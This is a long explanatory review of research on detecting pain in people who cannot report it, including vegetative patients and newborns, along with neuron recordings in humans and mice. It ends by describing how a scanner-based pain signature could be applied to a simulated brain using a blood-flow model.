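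Some researchers already use signatures to estimate distress when they don't want to interrupt people with questions. In the 2025 study *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, the team calculated scores from Čeko's signature of general unpleasantness for volunteers waiting through a countdown to a certain or uncertain threat. Collecting no ratings during the countdown avoids the risk that rating an emotion will change it, but it also means researchers can't check whether the scores matched how each person felt at each moment.

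### An active or a silent amygdala

If an unresponsive patient's amygdala reacts strongly to a shout, this suggests that the brain registered the sound, and it may have begun to prepare the body for danger. The reaction is only weak evidence that the patient felt afraid, because the sound might just have been unexpected, and the amygdala can respond to threats that people never notice. Activity elsewhere in the brain might help show whether the patient felt fear, but researchers haven't established how often existing fear signatures wrongly indicate fear in such patients.

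If the amygdala didn't respond to the shout, the patient would be less likely to have been frightened by it, provided that they could hear it and the scanner could have detected a response. But the lack of a response would be little evidence against fear that had already lasted several minutes, and even less against fear that began inside the body. A patient who can't get enough air could be as terrified as S.M. was when she tried to pull off her mask, without any activity in the amygdala.

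## Patients and infants who cannot report pain

After a severe brain injury, some people come out of a coma and open their eyes, sleep and wake, but do nothing that looks deliberate and show no other sign of awareness. Doctors call this the vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Patients in a minimally conscious state show definite but inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a relative with their eyes, but can't communicate reliably. Both groups regularly undergo care that would hurt a fully conscious person, including muscle stretching, airway suction and urinary catheter changes.

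By the usual definition, someone in a vegetative state has no experiences and therefore feels no pain, but doctors diagnose the condition from behaviour. *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* (Markl, Yu and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey of 2,059 European health workers in which 56% of doctors and 68% of other care staff believed that these patients can feel pain.

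### The Liège scans

The best-known attempt to look for pain in patients who cannot report it comes from the University of Liège. *Cortical processing of noxious somatosensory stimuli in the persistent vegetative state* (Laureys, Faymonville and colleagues, 2002) used PET to measure brain blood flow in 15 vegetative patients and 15 healthy people while electric pulses stimulated a nerve at the wrist. The healthy volunteers found the pulses between highly unpleasant and painful. *Perception of pain in the minimally conscious state with PET activation* (Boly, Faymonville and colleagues, 2008) repeated the procedure with five minimally conscious patients and compared them with both earlier groups.

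Because the researchers couldn't ask patients how strong the pulses felt, they increased the current until the brain's electrical response stopped growing, then kept the current at that level. The pulses came about five times a second, for 70 seconds at a time.

| Group | Average current | Regions that responded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 healthy people | 7.4 mA | Thalamus, somatosensory cortices, insula, cingulate cortex, parietal and prefrontal areas |
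| 5 minimally conscious patients | 8.6 mA | Largely the same regions, but over a smaller area and mostly on one side |
| 15 vegetative patients | 14.2 mA | Midbrain, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex only |

The vegetative patients received the strongest pulses on average, though the differences in current were not statistically significant, so weak stimulation probably does not explain their limited response. Their brains used only 40% of the normal amount of energy overall, but the primary somatosensory cortex still responded.

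The Liège team also examined how closely activity in the primary somatosensory cortex was linked to activity elsewhere in the brain during the pulses. In the vegetative patients, it was not linked to activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex or in parietal, premotor and prefrontal areas. Laureys and colleagues concluded that the response was isolated from the rest of the cortex. In the minimally conscious patients, many of these links were intact, but the links with two areas near the midline were weaker than in healthy people. Other researchers associate these two areas with thoughts about oneself.

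No region responded significantly less in the minimally conscious patients than in the healthy group. This is weak evidence that the responses were equal, because there were only five patients and their activated area was only about a third as large as the healthy group's. The difference from the vegetative patients is more convincing because it was statistically significant despite the small numbers. The minimally conscious patients' wider brain response would not have been apparent from their behaviour. None of the five moved a hand towards the painful spot, and three only stiffened into a stereotyped posture.

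Boly and colleagues interpret the wider network as a likely sign that the patients consciously perceived the pulses. They didn't rely on the insula alone, because it can respond to painful heat in people under general anaesthesia. They argue that sensory areas and the frontoparietal cortex were active together, which they regard as both necessary and sufficient for conscious perception. They base this principle on studies of healthy people, most of which tested vision or touch.

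Even if the principle is right, it would show that the patients noticed the pulses, not that the pulses hurt. Both studies compared stimulation only with rest. An equally noticeable but painless event, such as a series of loud tones, might have activated much of the same network.

Boly and colleagues argue that, given their findings, doctors should give minimally conscious patients analgesics, especially during surgery and other invasive procedures. They consider the evidence too weak to justify leaving painful conditions untreated in vegetative patients, and note that analgesics may also prevent harmful surges of stress hormones. They warn that group results can't guide an individual's care, because this kind of PET can't reliably map one patient's response. That warning also applies to the 2002 study, which described the same limited pattern in every patient.

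### Wider responses in some vegetative patients

Other researchers soon found more activity in vegetative patients than the first Liège study had. In *Activation of a residual cortical network during painful stimulation*, Kassubek, Juengling and colleagues (2003) used PET to scan seven people who had been in a vegetative state for an average of 1.6 years after their brains were deprived of oxygen. Painful electrical stimulation activated the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices, the back of the insula and the cingulate cortex. The patients' heart rate, breathing and blood pressure also rose markedly.

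Markl and colleagues then ran the first such study with fMRI, which let them examine each patient separately. They scanned 30 vegetative patients and 15 healthy people while alternating one minute of electric pulses to a finger with one minute of rest. Sixteen patients (53%) responded in at least one of the chosen brain regions. The team counted 15 patients as having a "sensory" response and nine as having an "affective" response, which meant activity in the anterior cingulate cortex or the front of the insula.

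The sensory figure relies on a broad definition of sensory regions. It includes the cerebellum, which the researchers acknowledge is not usually part of the pain matrix, and eight of the 15 patients counted responded in no other sensory region. Only three of the 30 patients had a significant response in the primary somatosensory cortex, the area that responded in all of the first Liège patients. Weaker pulses may explain part of this difference. Healthy volunteers rated them at just under 4 out of 10, a level the team chose for ethical reasons.

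The healthy group's results also show that people can feel pain without a significant response in the affective regions. All 15 said the pulses hurt, but six had no such response, including the two who reported the most pain, at 7 and 6 out of 10. A test for pain based on this activity would have missed 40% of these healthy, fully conscious people. Markl and colleagues suspect that age was the reason, because the six were on average 18 years older than the rest.

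Surprisingly, patients who reacted more to pain at the bedside, for example by pulling a limb away, tended to have fewer active brain regions. The team points out that an injury can damage the pathways for feeling and for movement separately. This would explain finding no correlation between reactions and brain activity, but not a negative one, so chance or differences in the injuries may have contributed.

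The researchers think it would be risky to insist that the patients with affective responses felt nothing. However, they too compared the pulses only with rest, and they say the next step is to compare them with painless touch. Some of the patients may also have been conscious without showing it. Contrada, Morone and colleagues (2026) report in *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients* that in some groups of patients who follow no commands at the bedside, nearly a quarter have brain activity that indicates deliberate mental effort. Wider responses in a few patients could therefore mean that vegetative patients feel pain, that a few of them were misdiagnosed, or that these regions can respond without experience.

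### Painful pulses, sounds and lights

An EEG study compared painful stimuli with painless ones, which the scan studies did not do. In *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli*, De Tommaso, Navarro and colleagues (2015) tested five patients in a vegetative state, three in a minimally conscious state, one emerging from that state, and 11 healthy people. Each received painful laser pulses on the hand, painless electric pulses, tones and flashes of a checkerboard in random order, at least ten seconds apart. The researchers looked for the large wave at the crown of the head that follows sudden stimuli of any kind.

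The laser produced this wave in all nine patients, although it arrived later than in healthy people. The painless stimuli produced it inconsistently. One vegetative patient showed it only in response to the laser, and only one patient showed it in response to every stimulus. All the patients had earlier, more basic responses to sound and light, so problems with their eyes or ears do not explain the missing waves. De Tommaso and colleagues suggest that a severely injured brain may give priority to pain because pain signals danger to the body.

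This is better evidence than a comparison with rest, but the stimuli were not matched for salience. The healthy volunteers rated the laser at 5 to 7 on a ten-point pain scale, whereas the tone was moderate in volume and the electric pulse was clearly painless. The laser may have been the only one of the four stimuli strong enough to reach the cortex of the most damaged brains. The size of the laser response was also unrelated to the patients' level of consciousness or to how they reacted to pain at the bedside. Responses to the painless stimuli distinguished vegetative from minimally conscious patients with 90% accuracy, so they may reveal more about a patient's awareness than the laser response does.

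Near-infrared spectroscopy is more practical than a scanner because staff can use it at the bedside. It shines light through the scalp to estimate blood oxygen in the outer cortex. In *Evaluation of pressure-induced pain in patients with disorders of consciousness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it on 15 patients while pressing on a fingernail or toenail with increasing force until the patient reacted or the pressure reached a safety limit. No region showed a significant change in oxygen levels, but signals from the sensory, motor and prefrontal areas rose and fell together much more closely during the pressure, with correlations above 0.9. The researchers propose this connectivity as a possible marker of pain.

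That conclusion is premature. The study had no painless pressure for comparison and no healthy group. Recorded instructions such as "start stimulation" accompanied the pressure, so the patients may have been responding to the voice. By design, many trials also ended with the patients moving or grimacing, and movement or a rise in blood pressure can affect signals across the whole scalp. The light can't reach the insula or other deep regions.

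### Bedside scales

Most doctors don't have this equipment and rely on what they can see and hear. The best-known scale made for these patients is the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised. An examiner presses on the patient's fingernail for at least five seconds, then scores movement, sounds and facial expression, each from 0 to 3. A patient who pulls the hand away (2), makes no sound (0) and grimaces (2) scores 4 out of 9. One who reaches for the painful spot (3), groans (1) and cries (3) scores 7.

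De Tommaso and colleagues report that the scale's developers compared the scores of 64 patients at rest, after taps on the shoulder and during pressure on the nail. Scores for movement, sounds and facial expression were higher during the pressure, but scores for eye responses were not, so the developers dropped that fourth item. They proposed a score of 4 as the threshold for possible pain. In a later PET study, part of the anterior cingulate cortex used more energy in patients with higher scores.

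The scale can distinguish a press from a tap, but reflexes alone could produce the difference in response. According to *Can they Feel?*, a paper on pain and pleasure in unresponsive patients, changes in posture, heart rate and breathing can occur without awareness, so they are not reliable evidence of felt pain. The scale can also miss pain in someone who is paralysed or has lost feeling in the hand.

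One way to miss fewer cases is to replace pressing on a fingernail with something that seems to bother the particular patient. In *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*, Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024) asked the relatives and staff of 61 patients what caused an unpleasant reaction. The most common answer was opening a clenched left hand. Scores were typically 0.5 to 1.5 points higher with the personal stimulus than with the nail press. Some of that increase came from the method, because the team chose whichever stimulus had consistently produced the highest scores. But the personal stimulus is useful in practice because opening a clenched hand is part of a patient's daily care, unlike pressing on a fingernail.

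### A test of anticipation

*Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple test of whether patients anticipate pain rather than only react to it. The examiner gently touches the patient's middle finger for about two seconds, then presses hard on the nail about a second later. The examiner repeats this up to three times and watches whether the patient starts to withdraw the hand at the gentle touch. Patients who don't are tested again with no gap between the touch and the press, which should be easier to learn.

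The team screened 61 patients and tested 57. Three of the other four didn't move in response to pain, and one pulled away from every touch. The table divides minimally conscious patients into those with signs of language, such as following a command, and those without.

| Diagnosis | Patients who anticipated the pain |
|---|---|
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Minimally conscious, with signs of language | 10 of 11 (91%) |
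| Minimally conscious, without signs of language | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Vegetative state | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The one vegetative patient who passed also had EEG responses that suggested more complex processing than the diagnosis implied, so Sangare and colleagues think this person was probably minimally conscious. Passing the test didn't significantly predict who would recover consciousness within six months.

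Healthy people seem to learn across a gap only when they are aware that one event predicts the other. But other researchers have reported similar learning during sleep and even under anaesthesia, so Sangare and colleagues conclude that the test reveals a working cortical network, which may or may not come with conscious experience. A simpler explanation for some of the withdrawals is that a finger sore from a painful press may be more sensitive to any touch. Touching a finger that the examiner never pressed would help to rule this out.

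A pass still matters in practice to a doctor concerned about suffering, because if the patient is conscious, the sight or touch of someone about to carry out a painful procedure could itself be distressing. A failure means much less, since the test requires memory, attention and movement, none of which a person needs to feel pain.

### Whether pain needs the cortex

Most of these studies assume that more widespread cortical activity makes felt pain more likely. In *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, Wade and Hanrahan (2025) challenge that assumption. They argue that even patients who meet the criteria for unconsciousness probably have brief unpleasant experiences when something painful happens to them.

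Wade and Hanrahan start their argument from evolution. Animals acquired ways of detecting and avoiding harm very early, and in humans many of the circuits responsible are in the brainstem and midbrain, which often survive injuries that severely damage the cortex. The patients are awake for part of the day. During painful care they grimace, groan and shed tears, and their heartbeat speeds up. These reactions may lessen after a painkiller. Wade and Hanrahan also hold that the core of pain is being in an unpleasant state, and that knowing where it hurts or what the pain is like is secondary. A patient could then be in the unpleasant state without that knowledge. They would not understand the pain, would be unlikely to expect it, and would not remember it once it stopped.

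They give brain imaging a minor role. They think a person feels pain, rather than a brain or a muscle, so a scan can't show that an unconscious person is in pain. It can only help doctors estimate how likely that is.

The weak step in the argument is the inference from behaviour to experience. Wade and Hanrahan themselves describe grimacing and groaning in these patients as automatic behaviours that don't depend on consciousness or provide evidence of it, so it is unclear why the same behaviours should make an unpleasant experience likely. The effect of painkillers is also weak evidence, because a drug that blocks signals of tissue damage would reduce a reflex as well as a feeling.

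Contrada and colleagues argue instead that signals of tissue damage become conscious pain only when large networks across the brain integrate them with awareness, attention and a sense of self. If an injury has destroyed the brain's capacity to do this, the brainstem and even parts of the cortex may still process the signals while the patient feels nothing. On this account, doctors should first estimate how much integration a patient's brain can still support, and treat reactions as stronger evidence of conscious pain when that capacity is high.

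The evidence for this position, which links consciousness to wide networks, comes largely from people who could report what they noticed, and reporting requires memory, attention and language. That evidence would not include a brief unpleasant state that nobody could report, even if such states exist. Some people still feel pain after losing several typical pain regions, which shows that no fixed list of areas is essential. But these people have kept much of their cortex, so their cases can't show that the brainstem alone is enough for pain. Nobody has found a measurement that both sides would accept as decisive.

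### Newborns

Newborns can't report pain either, but unlike brain-injured patients, they have immature brains rather than damaged ones. Almost all of them will later be able to describe pain, though not the pain they felt in their first days.

In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) scanned ten newborns and ten adults while pressing a retractable point against each participant's foot, firmly enough to feel sharp but without breaking the skin. The prick activated 20 brain regions in the adults and 18 of those in the newborns. The other two were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that is involved in judging how good or bad things are. The researchers concluded that newborns probably experience pain much as adults do.

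The overlap between newborn and adult brain responses to painful stimuli makes it hard to argue that newborns have only spinal reflexes. It is weaker evidence about what they feel, because many of the same regions also respond to attention-grabbing stimuli that aren't painful. The lack of a response in two regions, including the amygdala, is not good evidence that pain bothers newborns less, because people without a working amygdala can still panic.

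In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (2020), Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, including Wager, adapted signatures trained on adults to the newborn brain and calculated how strongly infants expressed them during noxious stimulation. The NPS responded in both newborns and adults. SIIPS1, which was trained on differences in pain that the stimulus doesn't explain, did not respond in newborns as it does in adults.

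The difference may exist because the pathways that carry signals of tissue damage to the brain already work at birth, whereas a newborn has had little time to form the expectations that can influence SIIPS1. We cannot conclude from it that newborns suffer less, because a pattern that helps predict adults' ratings may have no connection with what makes pain unpleasant for a baby.

Applying an adult signature to infants also involves technical choices that affect the score. According to *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, researchers had to work out how blood flow in a newborn's brain follows nerve activity and develop separate methods for analysing the scans. If they had assumed the adult timing, they could have mistaken a delayed signal for a weak one.

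### Validity borrowed from healthy adults

Researchers can check a brain-based pain score against what healthy adults say they feel. Newborns and unresponsive patients can't report pain, so researchers assume that the link between brain activity and pain found in healthy adults also holds for them. They count brain activity as evidence for or against pain depending on whether it resembles the adult pattern. But a severely damaged brain might produce pain through an unusual pattern, or the usual pattern without pain, and researchers couldn't tell from the results that they had misjudged the patient.

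Researchers can also test a measure's validity by checking whether it differs between groups of infants whose responses ought to differ, and between stimuli that ought to have different effects, such as a needle that breaks the skin and a harmless touch. *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*, a plan for a review of an EEG measure in newborns, proposes both checks to find out whether the measure is good enough for trials of painkillers.

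A measure is probably useless if it fails these tests, but even if it passes, it might track nociception rather than felt pain, because a needle causes more of both than a touch does. This may not matter much for a drug trial, since doctors have a reason to use a drug that reduces the brain's response to a needle and has few side effects, even if they don't know exactly what the infant felt.

### Treatment without proof

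Doctors can treat possible pain without first proving that the patient feels it. A doctor who believes there is a 10% chance that cleaning a wound hurts a vegetative patient might give a mild painkiller to ten such patients. She can expect about nine of them to receive a drug they didn't need and one to be spared pain, which is easy to justify if the drug is cheap and safe.

Strong opioids make the decision harder, because sedation can hide the first signs that a patient is regaining awareness. Contrada and colleagues recommend that doctors assume pain is possible when they are uncertain, but look first for causes they can remove, such as an awkward position or a blocked catheter. If a drug is necessary, they suggest introducing it gradually and comparing the patient's behaviour and heart rate before and after. An improvement is a reason to continue the drug, though it doesn't prove that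 the patient was suffering.

Wade and Hanrahan disagree about consciousness but give similar advice, which is to minimize painful procedures, give painkillers in advance where appropriate, and not take a patient's stillness as proof of comfort.

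## Pain-related activity in single neurons and implanted electrodes

A brain scanner combines the activity of many neurons in each measurement, so some false positives from pain signatures might come from the scanner rather than from the brain. An emulation would avoid this problem because the computer stores separate values for each simulated neuron. If some neurons in a real brain fire only during pain, researchers could check only their counterparts in the emulation.

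A brain scan could miss a response specific to pain because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. Suppose that a voxel contains 400,000 neurons, of which 120,000 respond to anything startling and another 4,000 respond only to pain. A burn would activate 124,000 neurons, and an equally startling sound would activate 120,000. If each active neuron has the same effect on blood oxygen, the two responses differ by about 3%, which could easily be lost in the scan's noise. Recording from the 4,000 neurons individually would clearly distinguish the burn from the sound.

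### Neurons that respond to pain

The first direct evidence that people have pain-related neurons came from Hutchison, Davis and Lozano (1999), in *Pain-related neurons in the human cingulate cortex*. According to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, they recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex of 11 patients and found 11 neurons, in four of the patients, that responded to painful heat or pressure. None of these neurons responded to harmless touch, but three also fired when the patient expected a painful stimulus or watched someone else receive one. Electrically stimulating the area caused no pain, even where the team had found these neurons, though such stimulation produces unnatural activity.

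Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found similar neurons in rats, which responded both when a laser hurt the rat and when it watched another rat receive shocks. Most didn't respond to a sound the rat had learned to fear, so they weren't responding to just any threat. But a pain detector built on these cells could give a high score to a rat that was only watching another rat get shocked.

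In monkeys, neurons that respond only to painful stimuli seem to be very rare. In one experiment, 123 neurons near the secondary somatosensory cortex responded to stimulation of the body, but only five of them responded exclusively to painful pressure. In a later experiment, 21 of 244 neurons responded to painful heat, but about a third of those also responded to the sight of something new or threatening moving towards the same patch of skin. One neuron responded to painful heat on the face but to none of the harmless touches the researchers tried. They would have classified it as specific to pain in an ordinary pain experiment, but it also fired vigorously when an object approached the face.

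Single-neuron recordings therefore need the same painless controls as brain scans. Nobody can test every painless event, so the review recommends that researchers stop calling neurons "pain-specific" and instead estimate how likely pain is when a neuron fires.

A combination of neurons might respond only to pain even if no single neuron does. People can distinguish many colours with three kinds of colour receptor because each colour produces a different mixture of responses. Pain could likewise depend on a mixture of activity in neurons that also respond to other things. Access to every neuron would make this mixture easier to find, but researchers would still have to test whether it also occurs during matched painless events.

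### Electrodes in the insula

Electrodes implanted in patients usually record activity at a much coarser scale than single neurons. They pick up local field potentials, which combine the electrical activity of many neurons around each contact. But they track this activity to within thousandths of a second and don't depend on blood flow.

Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016), in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula*, studied six people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Together, the electrodes had 47 contacts in the insula. The patients received painful laser pulses on the hand, vibrations on a fingertip, loud tones and bright flashes, and rated all four as about equally intense on average.

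All four kinds of stimulus produced a large wave with two peaks, at the same electrode contacts in both the front and the back of the insula. The laser's wave came later, probably because the nerve fibres that carry signals from painful heat are slower. An algorithm then separated the recordings into independent sources. No source responded only to the laser, and sources that responded to all four stimuli accounted for 88% of the first peak of the laser response and 95% of the second.

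Liberati and colleagues point out that different neurons mixed together in the same tissue could have produced these matching waves, so the experiment doesn't rule out pain-specific cells in the insula. But it does show that recording inside the insula, rather than from outside the head, isn't enough to separate pain from other salient events.

Faster rhythms in the insula, at 40 to 90 cycles per second, seem to respond preferentially to painful heat. But *Insular responses to transient painful and non-painful thermal and mechanical spinothalamic stimuli* notes that the strength of these rhythms doesn't always match how much the heat hurts, for example when heat pulses arrive at constant, predictable intervals.

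### Reading chronic pain from implants

Implants can record for months while patients live at home, which makes them useful for studying pain that comes and goes by itself. In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) placed electrodes in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex of four people, three with chronic pain after a stroke and one with phantom limb pain. Over three to six months, the patients rated their pain several times a day while the implants recorded their brain activity.

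The researchers split each person's pain ratings at the median and trained a separate model per person to distinguish high-pain from low-pain recordings. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a random high-pain recording scores above a random low-pain one. The best models for the four people reached 0.67, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because the team tried up to nine combinations of brain areas per person. Attempts to predict the exact intensity rating did poorly for all four people.

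"Low pain" is also relative here. The average rating was 7.8 out of 10, so many low-pain recordings came from people who were still in considerable pain. The models learned to separate bad pain from worse pain, so they may not be able to recognise the absence of pain. Shirvalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have tracked arousal or attention rather than pain.

The models also did not work for every kind of pain. When the team applied heat to the patients' skin, the chronic-pain model predicted the heat pain in only one person, the one with phantom limb pain. New models trained on heat pain succeeded in only two people, and only if they included the cingulate cortex, whereas the chronic-pain models tended to rely more on the orbitofrontal cortex. Each person received at most 25 heat stimuli on the affected side, so a lack of data may partly explain the failures.

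In 2026, Saal, Khambhati and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*. They recorded over several days from electrodes in dozens of brain structures in six people with chronic nerve pain. The models that decoded pain states had a median area under the curve of 0.72 and did better than chance in five of the six people. The useful signals differed greatly from person to person, as they did in the fMRI decoders fitted to individual patients. Some tendencies were shared, including very fast activity in the salience network, which isn't specific to pain.

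*Naturalistic acute pain states decoded from neural and facial dynamics* (2025) describes models that distinguished high from low acute pain in 12 people with epilepsy, one person at a time. According to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, Shirvalkar said at a press briefing that the goal of such markers is to guide treatment, not necessarily to establish whether someone is in pain.

### A group of neurons in the mouse amygdala

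Researchers can record far more individual neurons in mice than in people. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) gave neurons in the basolateral amygdala a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and watched them through a tiny microscope mounted on each mouse's head. They pricked the hind paws of nine mice with a pin or put drops of very hot or cold liquid on the paws, and recorded 3,397 active neurons over several sessions.

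In mice, different painful stimuli activated overlapping sets of neurons, called the nociceptive ensemble. The more of the ensemble a stimulus activated, the more vigorously the mouse tried to escape.

| Response | Share of active neurons |
|---|---|
| Painful heat | 15% |
| Painful cold | 13% |
| Pinprick | 13% |
| Any of these three (the ensemble) | 24% |
| Light touch | 7% |
| Both the ensemble's stimuli and sugar water | 7% |
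| Painful stimuli and nothing else tested | 6% |

Most of the ensemble therefore responded to other things too. A light touch activated 18% of its neurons and a firmer touch activated 31%. Some neurons in the ensemble also responded to a foul smell, a bitter taste, a loud noise, a puff of air in the face or an electric shock to the feet.

The remaining 6% of neurons are the best candidates for a pain marker, but they didn't respond to the foot shocks, which presumably hurt. A detector that relied on them alone might miss some kinds of pain. The whole pattern of activity was more informative, because a classifier could use it to distinguish painful stimuli from unpleasant but painless ones.

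### Switching the neurons off

To test whether a neuron contributes to pain or is only active at the same time, researchers can silence it and observe what changes.

Corder's team pricked mice and used a genetic technique to make the neurons active during the pricks produce an artificial receptor. A drug that acts on this receptor could later silence those neurons. With the neurons silenced, the mice still pulled their paws away from a pin and noticed light pressure as easily as before, but they spent less time attending to the paw and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track that was painfully hot at one end and painfully cold at the other, they entered the painful zones more often and stayed longer.

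The drug had no such effect in mice without the receptor. Silencing the neurons didn't change how much the mice avoided the exposed parts of a raised maze, which is a common test of anxiety. It also didn't reduce their preference for sugar water. General drowsiness or a loss of all motivation is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

After a nerve injury, mice reacted to light touch as if it hurt, and touch activated a much larger part of the ensemble. When the researchers silenced the neurons that touch activated in these mice, the paws remained hypersensitive, but the mice made far less effort to protect them and became nearly indifferent to a cold floor.

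These experiments show that the silenced neurons help to produce protective behaviour, but not that the 6% that responded only to pain are responsible. The technique marked every neuron that was active enough during the pinpricks, including those that also respond to other events. In people, the amygdala may not be essential for the unpleasantness of pain, since the patient with extensive damage to both amygdalae still reacted strongly to pain.

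### Opioids and the cingulate cortex

Researchers can also use morphine, which makes pain bother some people less. In *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave mice a dose low enough to leave their reflexes unchanged. On a hot plate, mice without morphine usually began to lick a paw about one second after first pulling it away, while mice given morphine took about seven seconds.

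Deleting the main opioid receptor from neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex eliminated this delay. In mice that lacked the receptor everywhere, morphine had no effect on protective behaviour until the researchers restored the receptor in the cingulate cortex alone. The two experiments are strong evidence that morphine reduces this behaviour at least partly by acting in the cingulate cortex.

The team then gave opioid-sensitive cingulate neurons an artificial receptor that let a different drug quiet them. In mice with chronic nerve pain, quieting these neurons reproduced morphine's effects. Penn Medicine describes the approach as a possible gene therapy intended to relieve pain with less risk of addiction.

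Oswell and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a mouse's internal state directly, so they infer pain from patterns of licking, walking, grooming and stillness. A mouse that licks its paw less might find the pain less unpleasant, or might find it just as unpleasant but feel less urge to respond. Mice can't describe what they feel, and philosophers disagree over the same ambiguity in pain asymbolia.

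Experiments in which animals choose where to spend time are more informative. Rats normally come to prefer a place where they received pain relief. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* describes rats that lost this preference after researchers destroyed neurons in the front of the cingulate cortex that have opioid receptors. The pain-relief treatment still reduced the rats' hypersensitivity. They also learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so they could still link places with rewards. The simplest explanation is that relief no longer felt good to them, but this too is an inference from behaviour.

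### Looking for these neurons in a simulated mouse

If researchers built a simulated mouse with a working amygdala and pathways for signals of tissue damage, they could look for a similar ensemble. They would simulate heat, cold and pinpricks, check whether the same amygdala neurons respond to all three, and then test those neurons with a wide range of painless events. They could also run the simulation from exactly the same starting state with and without the ensemble, or silence only the neurons that respond only to pain. If the simulated mouse still withdrew from the stimuli but showed less protective behaviour, the simulation would have reproduced the main result in living mice. Like that result, it would leave unclear what the animal feels.

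The particular neurons would differ from mouse to mouse, so researchers would have to find them again in each simulation. Which neurons respond may also change over time within one animal. Corder's team followed 3,223 neurons across days. About 24% belonged to the ensemble in a typical session, but only 11% kept responding to painful stimuli for more than a week.

Cell types are more likely to be shared. In uninjured mice, about 30% of the cingulate neurons activated by painful stimuli expressed the gene for the main opioid receptor. But a simulation that copied only wiring and firing would lack this receptor, so simulated morphine would have nothing to act on.

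An opioid's effect can also depend on what an individual has learned. In *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, Perez, Mineur and colleagues (2025) found that fentanyl reduced the activity of cingulate neurons in mice new to opioids, but not in tolerant mice in the place they associated with the drug. A simulated mouse might therefore respond to an opioid differently from another mouse with the same receptors.

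The chronic-pain decoders depend most on data from the individual. Shirvalkar's team needed 89 to 452 recordings per person, each paired with a pain rating, which a living or simulated mouse could not provide.

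## Applying a scanner-based classifier to simulated neurons

The NPS can only score a map of BOLD changes in a human brain, and a brain emulation has no BOLD signal unless its builders also simulated blood vessels and oxygen. Its output is a record of which simulated neurons fired and when, perhaps with their voltages. To get an NPS score, researchers would first need a forward model, a set of equations for calculating what a scanner would have recorded if the same activity had taken place in a living brain.

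No published study has applied the NPS or any other pain signature to a brain emulation. But researchers have often converted simulated neural activity into BOLD signals, and one team used such signals to predict how pleasant a person found a series of pictures.

### From spikes to a score

The conversion has six steps:

1. Divide the simulated brain into cubes the size of a scanner's voxels and average the neural activity in each one.
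2. Calculate how blood flow and oxygen would respond to that activity.
3. Sample the resulting BOLD signal as a scanner would, perhaps once a second.
4. Estimate how far each voxel's signal rose or fell during the stimulus compared with a resting baseline.
5. Shift and stretch the map until its regions line up with a standard human brain.
6. Multiply each voxel's value by its weight in the signature and add up the results.

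The first step requires some choices. Maith, Dinkelbach and colleagues (2022) describe one method in *BOLD Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy*, a paper about a program that simulates networks of neurons. The program averages the activity of each type of neuron, can express that average as a change from rest, and weights each type by its share of the neurons. Suppose 80% of a voxel's neurons are excitatory and their firing rises by 50%, while the other 20% are inhibitory and their firing doubles. The voxel's input to the next step is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.6.

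### Equations for blood and oxygen

Most modellers use the Balloon-Windkessel model for the second step. It treats the small veins in a voxel as a balloon that swells when more blood flows in than out. Arhin and Sanyal (2026) give a standard form in *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes*. In slightly different notation, it is:

ds/dt = z − κs − γ(f − 1)

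df/dt = s

τ × dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ × dq/dt = f × [1 − (1 − E₀)^(1/f)] / E₀ − v^(1/α) × q/v

BOLD change = V₀ × [k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

Here ds/dt is the rate at which s changes over time. The values of κ and τ in the table are the defaults in *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (2019), and the other constants are typical choices.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
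|---|---|---|
| z | Neural activity above its resting level | One very short burst |
| s | Chemical signal that widens blood vessels | 0.5 just after the burst |
| f | Blood flow, relative to rest | Starts at 1 |
| v | Volume of blood in the veins, relative to rest | Starts at 1 |
| q | Deoxyhaemoglobin (haemoglobin without oxygen) in the veins, relative to rest | Starts at 1 |
| κ | Rate at which s decays | 0.64 per second |
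| γ | Strength of the feedback from blood flow | 0.32 |
| τ | Average time blood takes to pass through the veins | 2 seconds |
| α | Stiffness of the veins | 0.32 |
| E₀ | Share of the blood's oxygen that tissue extracts at rest | 0.4 |
| V₀ | Share of the voxel that venous blood occupies at rest | 0.04 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃ | Constants that depend on the scanner and the tissue | 2.77, 0.4 and 0 |

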